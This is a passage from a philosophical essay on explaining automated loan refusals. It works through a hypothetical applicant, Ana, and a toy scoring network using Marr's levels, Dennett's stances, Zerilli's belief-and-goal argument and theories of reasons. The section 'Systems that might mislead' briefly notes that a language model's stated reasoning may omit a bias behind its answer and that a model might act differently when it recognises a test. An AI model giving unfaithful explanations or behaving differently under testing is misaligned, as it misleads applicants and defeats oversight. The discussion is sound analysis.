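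Interpretability tools could help judges enforce a duty to explain, such as the one the CJEU has recognised, by showing that the company is able to comply. But the duty would compel the explanation, and the tools would only make it practicable. SCHUFA, for instance, cited trade secrecy, not ignorance, when it withheld its weighting. American credit scoring also suggests that law matters more than tools. Selbst and Barocas reported in 2018 that modern credit models appeared to be fairly simple, and thought the likely reason was the laws that make lenders explain refusals. If they are right, lenders under a duty to explain mostly avoided models they couldn't explain, rather than waiting for tools to interpret them.

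Lack of access is another obstacle. Mechanistic tools work on weights and activations, so an outsider can't use them on a bank's private model unless the bank grants access. Some people don't even know there is a model to ask about. Selbst and Barocas note that consumers are unaware of many of the scores companies compute about them, often because those companies sell to other businesses and don't deal with the public.

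Better tools might even give companies more to hide. A lender that discovers which patterns its model relies on has learned something its competitors would pay for, and trade-secret law protects the discovery only if the lender restricts access to it. Lenders also worry that applicants who know the rules will manipulate them. Somebody with a missed payment who saw Ana's eleven numbers would learn to put off moving house until after applying for a loan. Waiting would protect her score without making her any likelier to repay, so the bank has a reason to conceal its rules from her. But she would also learn to stop missing payments. Selbst and Barocas doubt that such changes deserve to be called gaming, since a person who starts paying on time may really have become a better borrower. The bank has hardly any reason to conceal its rules from an applicant who would respond that way.

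## Marr's three levels applied to a decision system

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to introduce three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. Someone can know that the register adds up prices without knowing whether it works in binary, and an engineer can trace every wire in it without learning why it adds prices instead of multiplying them. Cognitive scientists still use Marr's scheme, and it helps show which parts of Ana's question a description of the bank's network could answer.

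### The cash register

Marr's computational level covers what a device computes and why. In his example, a cash register computes addition. However the numbers are written, their order doesn't affect the sum, and adding zero changes nothing. The reason for using addition comes from how prices should combine when someone shops. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two groups. Buying something and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. According to Marr, these conditions define addition, so addition is the right thing for the register to compute.

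The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what procedure it follows. A cash register might use ordinary digits, add from the right and carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical form that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

Marr thought the levels constrained one another only loosely, and that the computational level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. But he thought some phenomena, such as the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb, should be explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of vision.

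### Ana's network on three levels

At the computational level, Ana's network turns an income, a number of missed payments and a number of years into a score, and her formula specifies this calculation exactly. If the bank built the network to predict repayment, the "why" would be that past borrowers with higher scores repaid more often, a fact the formula doesn't contain.

At the algorithmic level, the network works out Ana's income to spare and her missed payments not offset by a settled address, then subtracts one from the other. Another network could reach the same scores by a different route. Suppose it has four units:

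$$A=\max(0,\,I-30),\quad B=\max(0,\,10m),\quad C=\max(0,\,2y),\quad D=\max(0,\,2y-10m)$$

$$\text{score}=A-B+C-D$$

This network subtracts ten points for each missed payment, adds two for each year at the address, and then subtracts any credit for years that exceeds the deduction for missed payments. Ana gets $6-10+2-0=-2$ and Ben gets $6-10+10-0=6$. The two networks produce the same output for every possible applicant, but a researcher examining their internals would find different features and a different circuit. No unit in the new network stands for "missed payments not offset by a settled address".

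The answers to Ana's three comparisons (with an approval today, with Ben, and with herself last year) are the same under either network, because they depend only on which inputs lead to which scores. Looking inside a large model may still be a good way to discover that relationship.

Researchers disagree about where weights, features and circuits belong. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with circuits in the brain. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also describes mechanistic interpretability as strongest at that level, but says it can in principle identify algorithms. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, place the study of features and circuits at the middle, algorithmic level, because it examines what a network represents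 and what operations it performs on those representations.

Most of this work seems to fit better at the middle level. Ana's eleven numbers are not physical parts, since a bank's computer and a person with a pencil can both use them. In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr proposed four levels, with one for particular mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. Bare weights would fit there quite well. Features and circuits are more informative than weights because they come with an interpretation. Without an interpretation, as Davies and Khakzar point out, the levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with its activations as the representations and its whole calculation as the algorithm.

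The boundaries between Marr's levels blur in trained networks. Ku and colleagues acknowledge this for the line between algorithm and implementation, and the line between computation and algorithm can blur too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add like a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It reports that networks with different circuits share a more abstract solution, which it calls both a computational-level solution and an algorithm. The implementation level may also be too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, divides it into three.

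People also apply the levels to different things. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) was an early attempt to apply them to machine learning. Davies and Khakzar object that its analysis of one system treats the training procedure as the algorithm, which leaves open what the trained network represents and does. So anyone who calls an explanation "algorithmic" must also say whether it concerns how the bank's network got its weights or how it scored Ana.

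### Zednik's four questions

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses Marr's levels to work out what different people need to know about an opaque system. His main example is a model that assesses loan applicants. He borrows a list of the groups involved from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, and matches each group with the questions it is likely to ask.

| Question | Marr's level | What would answer it | Who mainly asks it |
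|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Which outputs it gives for which inputs | Staff who enter the data |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The pattern in the world that its outputs track | Staff who act on the score, regulators, past applicants whose data trained the model, decision subjects |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | Its internal steps and categories | Developers |
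| Where does it do it? | Implementation | The hardware that carries out each step | Mostly developers |

Decision subjects therefore ask "why", and Zednik thinks they can get an answer by "looking out" at the world instead of looking inside the system. The model links a coded income to a coded risk. Explaining why it does so means showing that this link corresponds to a real one between people's incomes and their risk of defaulting. He adds that the data belong to the applicant, while the processes that handle them belong to the company. Writing before the CJEU's two rulings, he thought EU law supported this view, since it might entitle applicants to know which factors contributed to a decision but not how the system calculated it.

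Zednik's "why" comes close to the question from Hesse about the flat, though stating a link between homes and repayment would only begin to answer it. "Why me rather than Ben?" fits the scheme less well. Working out both scores would answer it, so it looks like a "what" question. Zednik could reply that Ana wants to hear about her years in a flat, not about a variable called $y$, and that he counts this interpretation as answering "why". That is fair, but his "why" then covers both which facts about Ana made the difference and why those facts go with repayment. A lender can tell her the first without the second, as in the American notices that give only "length of residence".

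It is also unclear whether "how" questions belong mainly to developers. Zednik imagines a model that has learned to sort applicants into categories resembling character traits, and that classes the victim of a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. He says developers would benefit from knowing about such categories, but the applicant surely would too. Someone whom a bank treats as reckless because a fraudster once cheated them has a specific complaint. They might never discover it from a list of inputs, which is a reason to look inside the model.

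### A function that suits its task

In Zednik's scheme, regulators also ask "why", for instance to find out whether a model links a foreign place of birth with high risk. Suppose it does, and that foreign-born borrowers did default more often in the past. The model then tracks a real pattern, which fully answers Zednik's question. The regulator must still decide whether a lender may use that pattern against people, and more evidence that the model matches the world would not settle that.

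Zednik also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Asking "why" exposes this fault because the function doesn't suit the task. But Ana's complaint could still be valid even if the function suited its task perfectly.

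Marr's top level does explain why this function suits this task, but not whether predicting repayment from these inputs is a fair basis for refusing Ana a loan. Daniel Dennett's design stance, which explains a thing by what it is for, has the same limit. The limit is easy to miss with the cash register because nobody disputes its task. The theory of addition explains a customer's total, but not whether the bread is too expensive.

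In a more recent example, Ku and colleagues treat a language model's training objective, mainly predicting the next piece of text, as its computational level. They describe work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned from this objective that models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The researchers found this good explanation without looking inside the model, but the fact that "30" is a common number is no reason to believe that a list has 30 letters.

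Marr's top level arguably has room for justification, since the register's conditions are already about what customers should pay. The bank could add conditions too, such as "no one should be refused a loan because they moved house". The present network would fail that test, since Ana would have got her loan if she had already spent four and a half years at her address. An account of the conditions and whether the network met them would be valuable to her, but it would take the conditions as given. If she and the bank disagreed about whether moving house should count, they would have to argue about lending, and they couldn't settle the question by examining the network.

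Conditions that everyone accepts may also fit many different functions. "Missing more payments should never raise a score" is hard to dispute, but it fits a network that gives two points for each year at an address just as well as one that gives three. Marr thought his shopping conditions singled out one operation, but no short list of obvious conditions does that for Ana's function.

A function can also work without anyone having a computational theory of it. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes this point about surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, which researchers often calculate with a language model. A theory at Marr's top level should state the goal of a computation, why that goal is appropriate and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. According to the paper, researchers who choose a particular model because its figures match human behaviour have chosen one implementation.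 Similarly, a bank that adopts a network because it fits the repayment records can show that the function worked on those records, but it hasn't yet explained why the function is appropriate.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has a more general doubt about Marr's levels. He thinks they suit specialised processes with a clearly defined task, such as parts of early vision, but do not extend to explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and reasons. Jurjako (2025) disagrees in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, arguing that the levels could apply to the whole mind given a suitable theory of what it does. Even if Bermúdez is right, his objection does not count against applying the levels to the network, because scoring loan applications is a highly specialised task. It matters more for the bank's choice to rely on the score, which is closer to something a person does.

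### A microprocessor with every part known

Ana's network is small enough to understand by reading it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the methods of neuroscience would have uncovered how a larger device works, one that engineers understand completely. They used the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already mapped the 3,510 transistors of a nearly identical version and all their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

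They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

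Other methods gave similarly misleading or shallow results. Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five examples Jonas and Kording present had no direct connection with it. A statistical test for which regions influence which others found some real connections and missed others. Reducing the whole chip's activity to six patterns picked out its clock signal and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. None of the methods recovered the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

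*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering and questions whether examining the processor is the best way to learn about the processes behind behaviour. The result is less damaging to interpretability than it may look, because a good mechanistic account of the chip exists and the methods failed to find it. Jonas and Kording also say that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and interpretability researchers can often design such tests. The experiment shows that a complete record of a device's parts and activity isn't a complete mechanistic account, because it leaves out what each part does.

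An investigator could make the same mistake on a small scale with Ana's network. Removing unit 2 raises her score to 6, which gets her the loan. An investigator who tested the network only on Ana might therefore label unit 2 "the refusal unit". But the network also refuses applicants with low incomes and no missed payments, and unit 2 plays no part in those refusals.

Even the engineers' account of the chip doesn't answer every "why?" question. It doesn't explain why a level of Donkey Kong is so hard, because the chip works the same way whichever game it runs. A player who wants to know that needs to hear about the people who designed the game.

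### Systems with no simpler description

Engineers designed the 6502 in parts that they could understand separately. Nobody designs a trained network's internals that way, and they might not have such parts. Marr (1977) raised a similar worry in an essay on what counts as a result in artificial intelligence. Some problems have what he called a Type 1 theory, a statement of what to compute and why, independent of any particular algorithm. Others may have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes solve the problem together and their interaction is "its own simplest description".

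Marr's candidate was predicting how a protein folds. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids, and only a few of them matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. If most of the forces are crucial at some stage, a theory that leaves any of them out for simplicity will give the wrong result. Marr noted that the most promising work at the time simulated the whole process in detail. He also said that the two types lie on a spectrum, and that we can rarely be sure which type a problem has. There may be a simple theory behind a large, clumsy program that its programmers missed.

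Ana's network clearly isn't an extreme case, since its formula fits on one line. A credit model with hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another might be. "Predict who will repay" wouldn't be a theory of such a model, just as "take the opponent's king", Marr's own example, isn't a theory of chess.

There might still be a short, accurate description of what the model computes, even if nothing inside it is simple. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic explanations can remain useful at the computational level even if the underlying mental processes don't use symbols. But a short description can fit most cases and still be wrong. Marr discusses an elegant theory by Béla Julesz about which visual textures people can tell apart. It made many correct predictions, but Julesz himself later found exceptions. Similarly, a bank might sum up its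 model in a rule that matches nearly all its decisions but misdescribes the one about Ana.

If the bank's model had no simpler description, Ana could still get an answer to "why me rather than Ben?" The bank could run her form again with Ben's years at the address and see whether the decision changed. But she couldn't get a general rule short enough to examine and dispute. Marr wrote that the only virtue of a Type 2 theory might be that it works, and that researchers should therefore judge it by its performance. He was writing about research programs, but a lender with such a model would also have to rely on its track record. That record could give Ana a reason to trust the model's predictions, but it wouldn't explain them.

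## Dennett's three stances and explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

A model with no short, exact description may still have a short one that is usually right. People predict each other this way all the time. We can't trace what happens in a friend's neurons, but we can be fairly sure she will duck if someone throws a brick at her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to explain why such predictions work and argued that they also work for some machines. John Zerilli builds on Dennett's ideas to argue that people a machine turns down usually need this kind of explanation and can do without a full account of the network.

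### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player taking what he calls the physical stance would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy from the keys through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle but take enormous labour. People mostly take the physical stance when something has broken, as when they predict that a machine full of flood water won't run.

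From the design stance, the player predicts the computer's next move from its program. If he knows the program's instructions, he can follow them without knowing what the computer is made of. He has to assume that every part works as designed, so a breakdown would make his prediction wrong.

From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent. He asks which move would be best given the rules, the goal of winning and the computer's information about the board, and expects it to make that move. He now assumes that the program is well designed as well as in working order. Dennett thought this was the only practical way to predict the best chess programs of 1971, which were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

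Dennett calls the computer's information "beliefs" and its goals "desires" without claiming that it really has either. A player who prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications will make exactly the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

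| Stance | How to predict the decision on Ana | What could make the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Trace the signals through the bank's computer | A mistake about the computer's state or about physics |
| Design | Put her inputs into the formula | A fault in the computer |
| Intentional | Ask whom a sensible lender would consider a bad risk | A fault, or a network that judges risk badly |

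Dennett's stances are strategies for making predictions that may or may not work, whereas Marr's three levels are kinds of questions about a computation, and these have answers even if nobody wants to predict anything. A single stance can cover two of Marr's levels. Dennett says that a design-stance prediction can treat strategy generators, multipliers or transistors as the smallest parts, and Marr would put the strategy generators at the algorithmic level and the transistors at the implementation level.

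The intentional stance doesn't match Marr's computational level either. Marr's theory of the cash register explains that the register adds, and why addition suits shopping, without mentioning beliefs. Ana's formula similarly states exactly what her network computes. The belief description, "It takes a recent mover with a missed payment to be a bad risk", only roughly describes that function, since the network would have approved her at an income of 43.

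### Whether the beliefs are real

If talk of beliefs is only a manner of speaking, Ana could reasonably ask why it should explain anything. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) approaches this problem with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. But if the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description. We may also ignore the exceptions and accept some errors in return for a simpler description.

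Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange a vast number of cells into a computer that plays chess. The whole grid would be visible, and anyone could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule. But an observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could ignore the individual cells and predict the computer's next move by looking for the best one. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would do vastly less work. Dennett concludes that she has found something real, which someone who knew only the rule and the state of each cell could easily miss.

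By this standard, describing Ana's network in terms of beliefs achieves little. Suppose applicants can have 100 different incomes, ten different numbers of missed payments and fifty different numbers of years at an address. The full list of decisions would have 50,000 entries, but the formula already reduces it to one line. A sentence about beliefs would be less accurate and hardly any shorter. For a network with a billion weights, a handful of beliefs that predicted most decisions would be much shorter than the formula.

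The philosopher Jerry Fodor, unlike Dennett, thinks beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the head. The two networks from the discussion of Marr give every applicant the same score, but only the original has a unit for missed payments that a settled address doesn't offset. On a view like Fodor's, an interpretability researcher might find the belief about recent movers in only one network, while on Dennett's view both have it because they behave identically. Ana's income, history and prospects of a loan are the same on either view, so the disagreement doesn't matter for most of her questions.

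Millhouse (2021) proposes a middle course of asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This test would help against a bank that used a long list of special cases to read flattering beliefs into its model.

### Zerilli's argument

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) applies Dennett's ideas to networks that learn from labelled examples, such as past borrowers marked as having repaid or defaulted.

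1. Institutions put these machines in jobs that people used to do. Unless there is a special reason to treat them differently, the standards for explaining a person's decision should apply to them too.
2. We normally assess human decisions through short explanations in terms of beliefs and goals.
3. Quite apart from that custom, an explanation is often good enough for assessing a decision if it is brief and tracks the system's behaviour.
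4. Descriptions of a network in terms of beliefs and goals can be brief and track its behaviour.
5. So a full account of the network is usually unnecessary for assessing its decisions.

The second premise fits ordinary practice. A court might explain a judge's light sentence by her belief that the offender was remorseful and her wish to rehabilitate him, and people assess a councillor's planning vote without scanning her brain.

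For the third premise, Zerilli explains what each condition contributes. Brevity helps the person understand why the decision went as it did, because an exhaustive account could bury the reason in detail. Prediction tests whether the explanation is true. If missed payments led to a refusal, someone who knows this should be able to predict what would happen to other applicants with missed payments. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a perfect simulation of a network would predict everything it did without helping us understand why.

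To support the fourth premise, he describes a network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 inputs. Its beliefs include the facts in those inputs, such as the prisoner's age, and the generalisations it learned in training. One might be that prisoners over 21 whose offences score above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk. Its goal is to assign a risk score. He admits that this goal is rather trivial while the beliefs are much richer, and that the hard part is finding out which generalisations the network has learned. He means only that something in our interpretation of the network plays the role that beliefs play in our interpretation of people, not that the network literally has beliefs.

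Suppose such a tool associated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with a high risk of crime. Zerilli points out that the prisoner could challenge his score by citing these beliefs alone. That seems right, and it is the best argument for Zerilli's position. A list of weights would help the prisoner's lawyer very little.

Zerilli grants that belief-and-goal explanations are sometimes not enough. If such an explanation doesn't predict reliably, it fails by his own standard. Engineers also need deeper explanations to repair and improve systems. Very simple systems may need fuller explanations because their outputs barely amount to decisions, although he adds that a belief-and-goal explanation of a simple system may already go deep. We may also know a system's reason but be unable to make sense of it, as with the link between asthma and survival.

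Ana's network has only two units, so it probably falls under his exception for simple systems. By his rule of thumb, the bank should give her the eleven numbers. His argument is about the much larger model that a bank might use instead.

### What Ana could dispute

Suppose a bank with a larger model tells Ana, "The model believes that a recent mover with a missed payment is a bad risk, and it aims to recommend only good risks." She can dispute the facts if she made the payment that the model counted as missed, or moved longer ago than her form suggests. She can ask for evidence that recent movers with a missed payment default more often. She can also accept the prediction but object to the aim, for instance because the bank is refusing people who would probably repay.

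A description of beliefs suits this better than a description of weights. Ana can look for evidence that a belief about recent movers is false, but she can't do the same for a weight of −2 on years at an address, which is neither true nor false. This favors the position that a belief-and-goal description is enough.

The sentence also omits income and the cut-off. If the larger model behaved like the small one, an income of 43 would have got Ana a loan, but she couldn't learn this from the sentence. It mentions her move and her missed payment, but not that the move explains why she did worse than Ben and the missed payment explains why she did worse than last year.

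An explanation may also state the wrong party's goal. A credit agency's model might have only the goal of predicting default, while the lender that uses its score wants to maximise profit. Zerilli says it is always safe to assume that a supervised network's goal is to give effect to its beliefs, but even if so, the lender can have other goals. A loan officer with the same beliefs, but a manager who set different goals, might have approved Ana.

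### Whether machines can stand behind their reasons

In *Zerilli*, a seminar handout on the paper, Michels (2024) records the objection that it may be a mistake to speak of AI "decisions", since deciding seems to require being able to do otherwise. This objection only slightly weakens the first premise, because a bank that replaces its loan officer with a model still turns people away, and they need to know why just as much as before.

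Peters (2022) raises a more serious difficulty in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People who give reasons for what they do often then regulate their conduct to fit those reasons. A loan officer who tells Ana that recent movers with missed payments are bad risks has made a commitment, which gives the officer some reason to refuse the next such applicant too, or to explain the difference. A tool that generates explanations for a network doesn't regulate the network's later decisions to fit them. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and that people may trust machine explanations too much because they expect the same commitment.

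How much this matters depends on whether the explanation is accurate. A network with fixed weights will treat identical applications identically without making any commitment, so a correct description of its behaviour stays correct until somebody retrains it. But if the description is wrong, the network won't change to match it, whereas a loan officer can start behaving as she said she did. The bank could make the commitment itself by promising to review any decision that doesn't match the explanation it gave. That would answer part of the objection, though the promise would come from people and not from the model. The objection can't settle the wider dispute over whether humans and machines should meet the same standard.

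### Predicting well with the wrong factor

The third premise faces a different problem, which is that a description can predict well and still name the wrong cause. Suppose nearly all of the bank's recent movers rent their homes and nearly all of its settled applicants own them. "The network considers a tenant with a missed payment a bad risk" would then predict decisions almost as well as the sentence about recent movers. But if Ana, a tenant, bought a flat and moved into it, her years at the address would reset to zero and, with the original network, her score would fall from −2 to −4.

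Zerilli can reply that an explanation must also work for new inputs. The sentence about tenants fails that test when somebody buys a flat and moves in. To tell the two descriptions apart, the bank could change one input at a time and hold the others fixed, as several existing explanation methods do. It would need to run the model but not to know what happens inside it, so this reply does not undermine his conclusion.

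However, Zerilli is sometimes more lenient. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. He says an explanation that cited race, which the model never received, would be misleading "in some measure" but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would draw attention to a correlation that partly results from discrimination.

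Whether he is right depends on who is asking. Someone checking for racial disparities would want to know that race predicts the scores. A prisoner contesting his own score needs to know that the model used his criminal record, because the record might contain an error. An explanation that cited race would give him no reason to check the record. For individual decisions, then, tracking should mean predicting how the score would change if the person's inputs changed, and a correlation across many cases isn't enough.

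### Errors that fall on one person

A short description will usually have exceptions, and a decision subject may be one of them. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over time, but they disagree about some important cases, and each treats his own mistakes as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs.

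This is tolerable for someone betting on many predictions, but less so for an applicant who wants to understand a single decision. Suppose two summaries of a bank's model each match 95 per cent of its decisions, but only one matches its refusal of Ana. The other is useless to her. Dennett allows that the physical and design stances can reveal details that Brown and Jones miss. If every short description leaves out the factor that led to Ana's refusal, somebody will have to examine the model in more detail to find it.

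Explanation methods that focus on a single decision avoid part of this problem. They describe how the model behaves for people very similar to Ana, not for everyone. Zerilli notes that the beliefs they produce may hold only locally and contradict one another. In Ana's original network, for example, another year at the same address would add two points to her score but nothing to the score of Emma, who has no missed payments. The bank could tell Ana that the network thinks years at an address matter and tell Emma that it thinks they don't. Both statements would be accurate near the case they describe, but if the two women compared letters, they would think one of them had been misled.

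Brevity and tracking can also conflict. Selbst and Barocas noted that methods of this kind struggle when many inputs contribute equally, and Zerilli accepts this. If forty small factors together led to a refusal, an explanation naming four of them might not predict the next decision, and one naming all forty would no longer be brief. There may then be no explanation that meets both of his conditions, and his argument doesn't settle which to give up.

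He also requires only that a belief-and-goal explanation of a machine predict its behaviour at least as well as human explanations predict human behaviour. But he admits that people's stated reasons may rarely allow an observer to predict their choices, in which case an explanation of a machine could meet this standard while predicting very little. It seems reasonable to expect more accurate explanations from a lender that uses a model, because it can test the model on thousands of altered applications in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

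### Systems that might mislead

Zerilli's confidence comes partly from assuming that the networks are honest. A corrupt parole officer might have a secret connection to a prisoner, and then knowing the officer's beliefs about reoffending wouldn't reveal why he released the man. Zerilli thinks supervised networks "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations", which is plainly true of Ana's network.

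The journal accepted his paper in October 2020, and the argument covers networks that learn to classify or score. It does not carry over safely to the language models of 2025 and 2026. A bank could ask one of these to read an application, recommend a decision and write the explanation. The model's goal would then depend on several kinds of training and on the bank's instructions, so it would no longer be the trivial one of reproducing labelled examples. The explanation would also be text the model generated, and a model's stated reasoning can leave out a bias that affected its answer.

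Ana doesn't need to know whether such a model has a motive to deceive, because a false explanation would misdirect her either way. The bank could still test the stated reason by changing the relevant facts on her form and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. That check works only if the model behaves in tests as it does with real applicants, and nobody can assume that if the model might recognise a test. Evidence from inside the model could then be useful even to someone who accepts the rest of Zerilli's argument.

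A related worry from the seminar that Michels summarises is that the approach may suit only easy tasks with clear conditions for success. Unlike sorting huskies from wolves, deciding who deserves a loan is not such a task, although predicting who will repay a loan comes closer.

### Assessing a decision without justifying it

Zerilli says that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals only purport to justify a decision. They let somebody who already knows the standards of good chess, fair sentencing or prudent lending judge whether the decision met them. This qualifies his earlier statement that anyone told that a chess computer moved its knight because that move ranked highest has received a justification for the move. Read alone, the earlier statement might suggest that the bank could justify refusing Ana by reporting what its model believed.

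His treatment of the classifier that used snow to identify wolves shows the difference. "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf" explains the classification, but it also shows that the classification was unjustified, because snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. Explaining a decision in terms of beliefs is therefore not enough to justify it.

Ana may not have the knowledge that Zerilli's assessor needs. She knows when she moved, but probably not how often recent movers default or what prudent lenders usually do about it. A consumer adviser or a regulator might be able to use the bank's sentence better than she can. To use it herself, she would also need the evidence for the belief and the bank's reasons for acting on it.

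Sometimes even an expert couldn't assess the belief. Zerilli lists puzzling correlations among the cases needing deeper, design-level explanations, but the missing information can lie outside the design, as in the asthma case. If nobody can find that information, he thinks it would be rash to dismiss the correlation just because it is counterintuitive. He accepts that a reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the decision was justified. If recent movers turned out to default more often and nobody knew why, Ana would know what the model "believed" about her, but the bank would still owe her an argument for acting on it.

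## Reasons, causes and the step from one to the other

Anyone who argues for acting on a prediction has to give a consideration that counts in favour of doing so, which philosophers call a normative reason. People also use "reason" for two other things, and all three can answer the question "why did the bank refuse her?"

### One refusal, three answers

Suppose a loan officer, rather than a network, had handled Ana's application. The officer saw that Ana had moved a year earlier, thought that people who move are unreliable, and refused her for that reason. In fact, people who have recently moved repay as well as anyone else. The officer had also skipped lunch and was in a harsh mood, and would have overlooked the move after eating. Ana's employer had decided to close her office, so she was about to lose the income she needed to repay the loan, but neither she nor the officer knew this.

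| | In this case | Its relation to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Normative reason | Ana is about to lose her income | Counts in favour of refusing her, though nobody acted on it |
| Motivating reason | Ana moved a year ago | The officer acted in the light of it |
| Merely explanatory cause | The officer skipped lunch | Helped bring the refusal about, but doesn't favour it and played no part in the officer's thinking |

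According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most if not all philosophers who now write on the topic accept the distinction between normative and motivating reasons, and several treat explanatory reasons as a third kind. One fact can be more than one kind of reason. If the officer had known about the closure and refused Ana because of it, the closure would have been both a normative and a motivating reason.

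A normative reason doesn't have to settle what to do. If a joke is funny but will embarrass somebody, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. So the bank needs more than a reason for refusing Ana to justify its decision. It has to show that refusing her was right, or at least permissible, given any reasons for lending to her.

The encyclopedia uses Othello to distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory ones. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. When he deliberates, he considers her supposed infidelity, not his belief in it. But she has been faithful, so his belief explains the murder. The same distinction applies when a bank tells Ana what its model predicts about recent movers. The prediction may help explain the refusal, but only the risk itself, if it is real, counts in favour of refusing her.

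### Anscombe's "why?" and Sellars's space of reasons

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "why?" applies. In this sense, a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a why-question about what the speaker did, but being startled was not her reason for doing it.

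A person can also reject the question. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer that he has mistaken for weed killer. Asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. Asked why he is spraying the lawn, he can answer that he wants to kill the weeds. The question applies to the same action under one description but not under the other. Someone who answers "no particular reason" still accepts the question, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money they have in their pocket.

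A bank could be in the gardener's position. If nobody there had noticed that the network takes points from people who move house, the staff could truthfully say they didn't know they were penalising movers. They could no longer say this if they carried on after Ana pointed it out. They might then say that they never aimed to penalise movers and only want to avoid losses. Anscombe has a similar case, in which a man pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says he was only doing his job. She notes that this isn't the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. Whatever the man or the bank's staff intended, the people in the house can demand a justification from him, and Ana can demand one from the bank.

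The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a related contrast in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He argued that saying someone knows something places her state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. One could trace how the figures on a screen led a clerk to say that Ana had missed a payment, from the light reaching the clerk's eyes to the movement of her lips. Calling the statement knowledge adds that the clerk was entitled to make it.

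### Davidson's "because"

Anscombe thought that reasons do not explain actions by causing them. On Singh's reading, to say that a man did something out of love of truth is to interpret what he did, not to report an event that caused him to do it. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, reports that many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. If they were right, a complete account of causes would leave out even the loan officer's own reason, and the case against mechanism would need little further argument.

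Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), did most to overturn that consensus. Davidson starts from a claim many of his opponents could accept. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and believes that her action is of that kind.

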